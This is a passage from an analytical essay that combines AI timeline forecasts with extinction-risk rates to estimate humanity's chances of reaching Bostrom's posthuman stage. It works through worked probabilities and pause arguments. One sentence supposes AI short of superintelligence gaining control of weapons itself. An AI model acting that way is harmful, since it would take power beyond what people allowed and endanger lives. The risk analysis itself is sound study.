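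Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's finding but objects to what the AI Futures Project infers from it. The chance of reaching superintelligence by a given date is the chance of automating AI research by then, multiplied by the chance of getting from there to superintelligence in time. METR's evidence is about automating AI research, so it bears only on the first factor. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually doubt the second, because AI may need data from fields where data is slow to collect. If a reader raises the first factor from 20% to 60% but leaves the second at 25%, the result rises only from 5% to 15%.

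Lifland and colleagues' second milestone is also weaker than superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, since AI can be better than the best experts without far exceeding them. Superintelligence might follow soon after the milestone if such AI improves itself quickly, but that further step is uncertain too.

These forecasts can replace the constant s. A reader who largely agrees with the AI Futures Project might give superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, 40% in the next ten years, and 10% after that, when it arrives at a rate of 0.005 a year. With h at 0.001, the chance that extinction comes first is about 2%. Almost nine-tenths of that comes from the cases in which superintelligence arrives late, because humanity then spends many more years at risk. A skeptic who gives the three periods 10%, 50% and 40% gets about 7%. The estimate therefore depends much more on a reader's view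 of late arrival than on whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2030.

### When faster progress brings more danger

All these calculations keep h fixed while s changes, but the two may rise together. AI short of superintelligence could help people design biological weapons, or could gain control of weapons itself. If h rose from 0.001 to 0.02 as s rose from 0.01 to 0.2, the chance of extinction first would stay at 9%, because both rates would be twenty times higher.

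Some people close to AI development expect the danger to rise soon. Mother Jones reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Such a disaster would still be far from extinction, for the reasons that separate the tournament's two questions. A twentyfold increase in h would put the yearly risk of extinction at 2%, and a high risk of mass death does not show that the risk of extinction is that high. But a reader who expects superintelligence within a few years has to consider the danger in those particular years rather than rely on an average from the tournament.

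### From superintelligence to the posthuman stage

The simulation argument depends on the posthuman stage, and short timelines do not necessarily improve humanity's chances of reaching it. Let d be the probability that humanity dies out between the two stages, supposing that it achieves superintelligence first. The probability of extinction before the posthuman stage is then

P(extinction first) + (1 − P(extinction first)) × d

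Suppose that slow progress gives a 9% chance of extinction before superintelligence, and that d is then 10% because people have had time to make AI safe. The total chance of extinction is about 18%. If fast progress lowers the chance of extinction before superintelligence to 0.5% but raises d to 20%, the total is about 20%, which is slightly worse. Lifland and colleagues urge companies to pause or slow down because they think developers are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. A pause would give other dangers more time to cause extinction first, but it would still improve humanity's chances if it reduced d enough.

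The interval after superintelligence could also be long. Bostrom's argument allows hundreds of thousands of years for the posthuman stage to arrive, and over such periods even natural hazards matter. At a rate of one in 870,000 a year, the chance of extinction within 200,000 years is about 21%, and at one in 87,000 it is about 90%. Both rates are upper limits, and a civilization with superintelligence could probably deflect asteroids. But although these limits imply a low risk over a single century, they don't rule out a high risk over 200,000 years.

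Both probabilities are forecasts for humanity, not estimates of f_P, the fraction of all civilizations at our level that reach the posthuman stage. They depend on facts about the Earth, such as how fast Anthropic's research is going, that may not hold for other civilizations. But if humanity is typical, they limit how confident a reader can be in the first disjunct of the simulation argument, that f_P is close to zero. If that disjunct is true, humanity will almost certainly fail to reach the posthuman stage. So a reader who gives humanity an 80% chance of reaching it can give the disjunct a credence of at most about 20%. The credence could be as low as zero, for instance if the reader is sure that every civilization has the same 80% chance.

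Reaching superintelligence would reduce this credence but leave much of it in place. Suppose a reader gives 10% to nearly all civilizations failing before superintelligence, 10% to nearly all failing between superintelligence and the posthuman stage, and 80% to nearly all passing both. If humanity then built a superintelligence, the first possibility would become negligible, and the second would rise to about 11%. The reader's credence that f_P is close to zero would fall from 20% to about 11%, all of it from the possibility that nearly all civilizations fail in the stage humanity had just entered.
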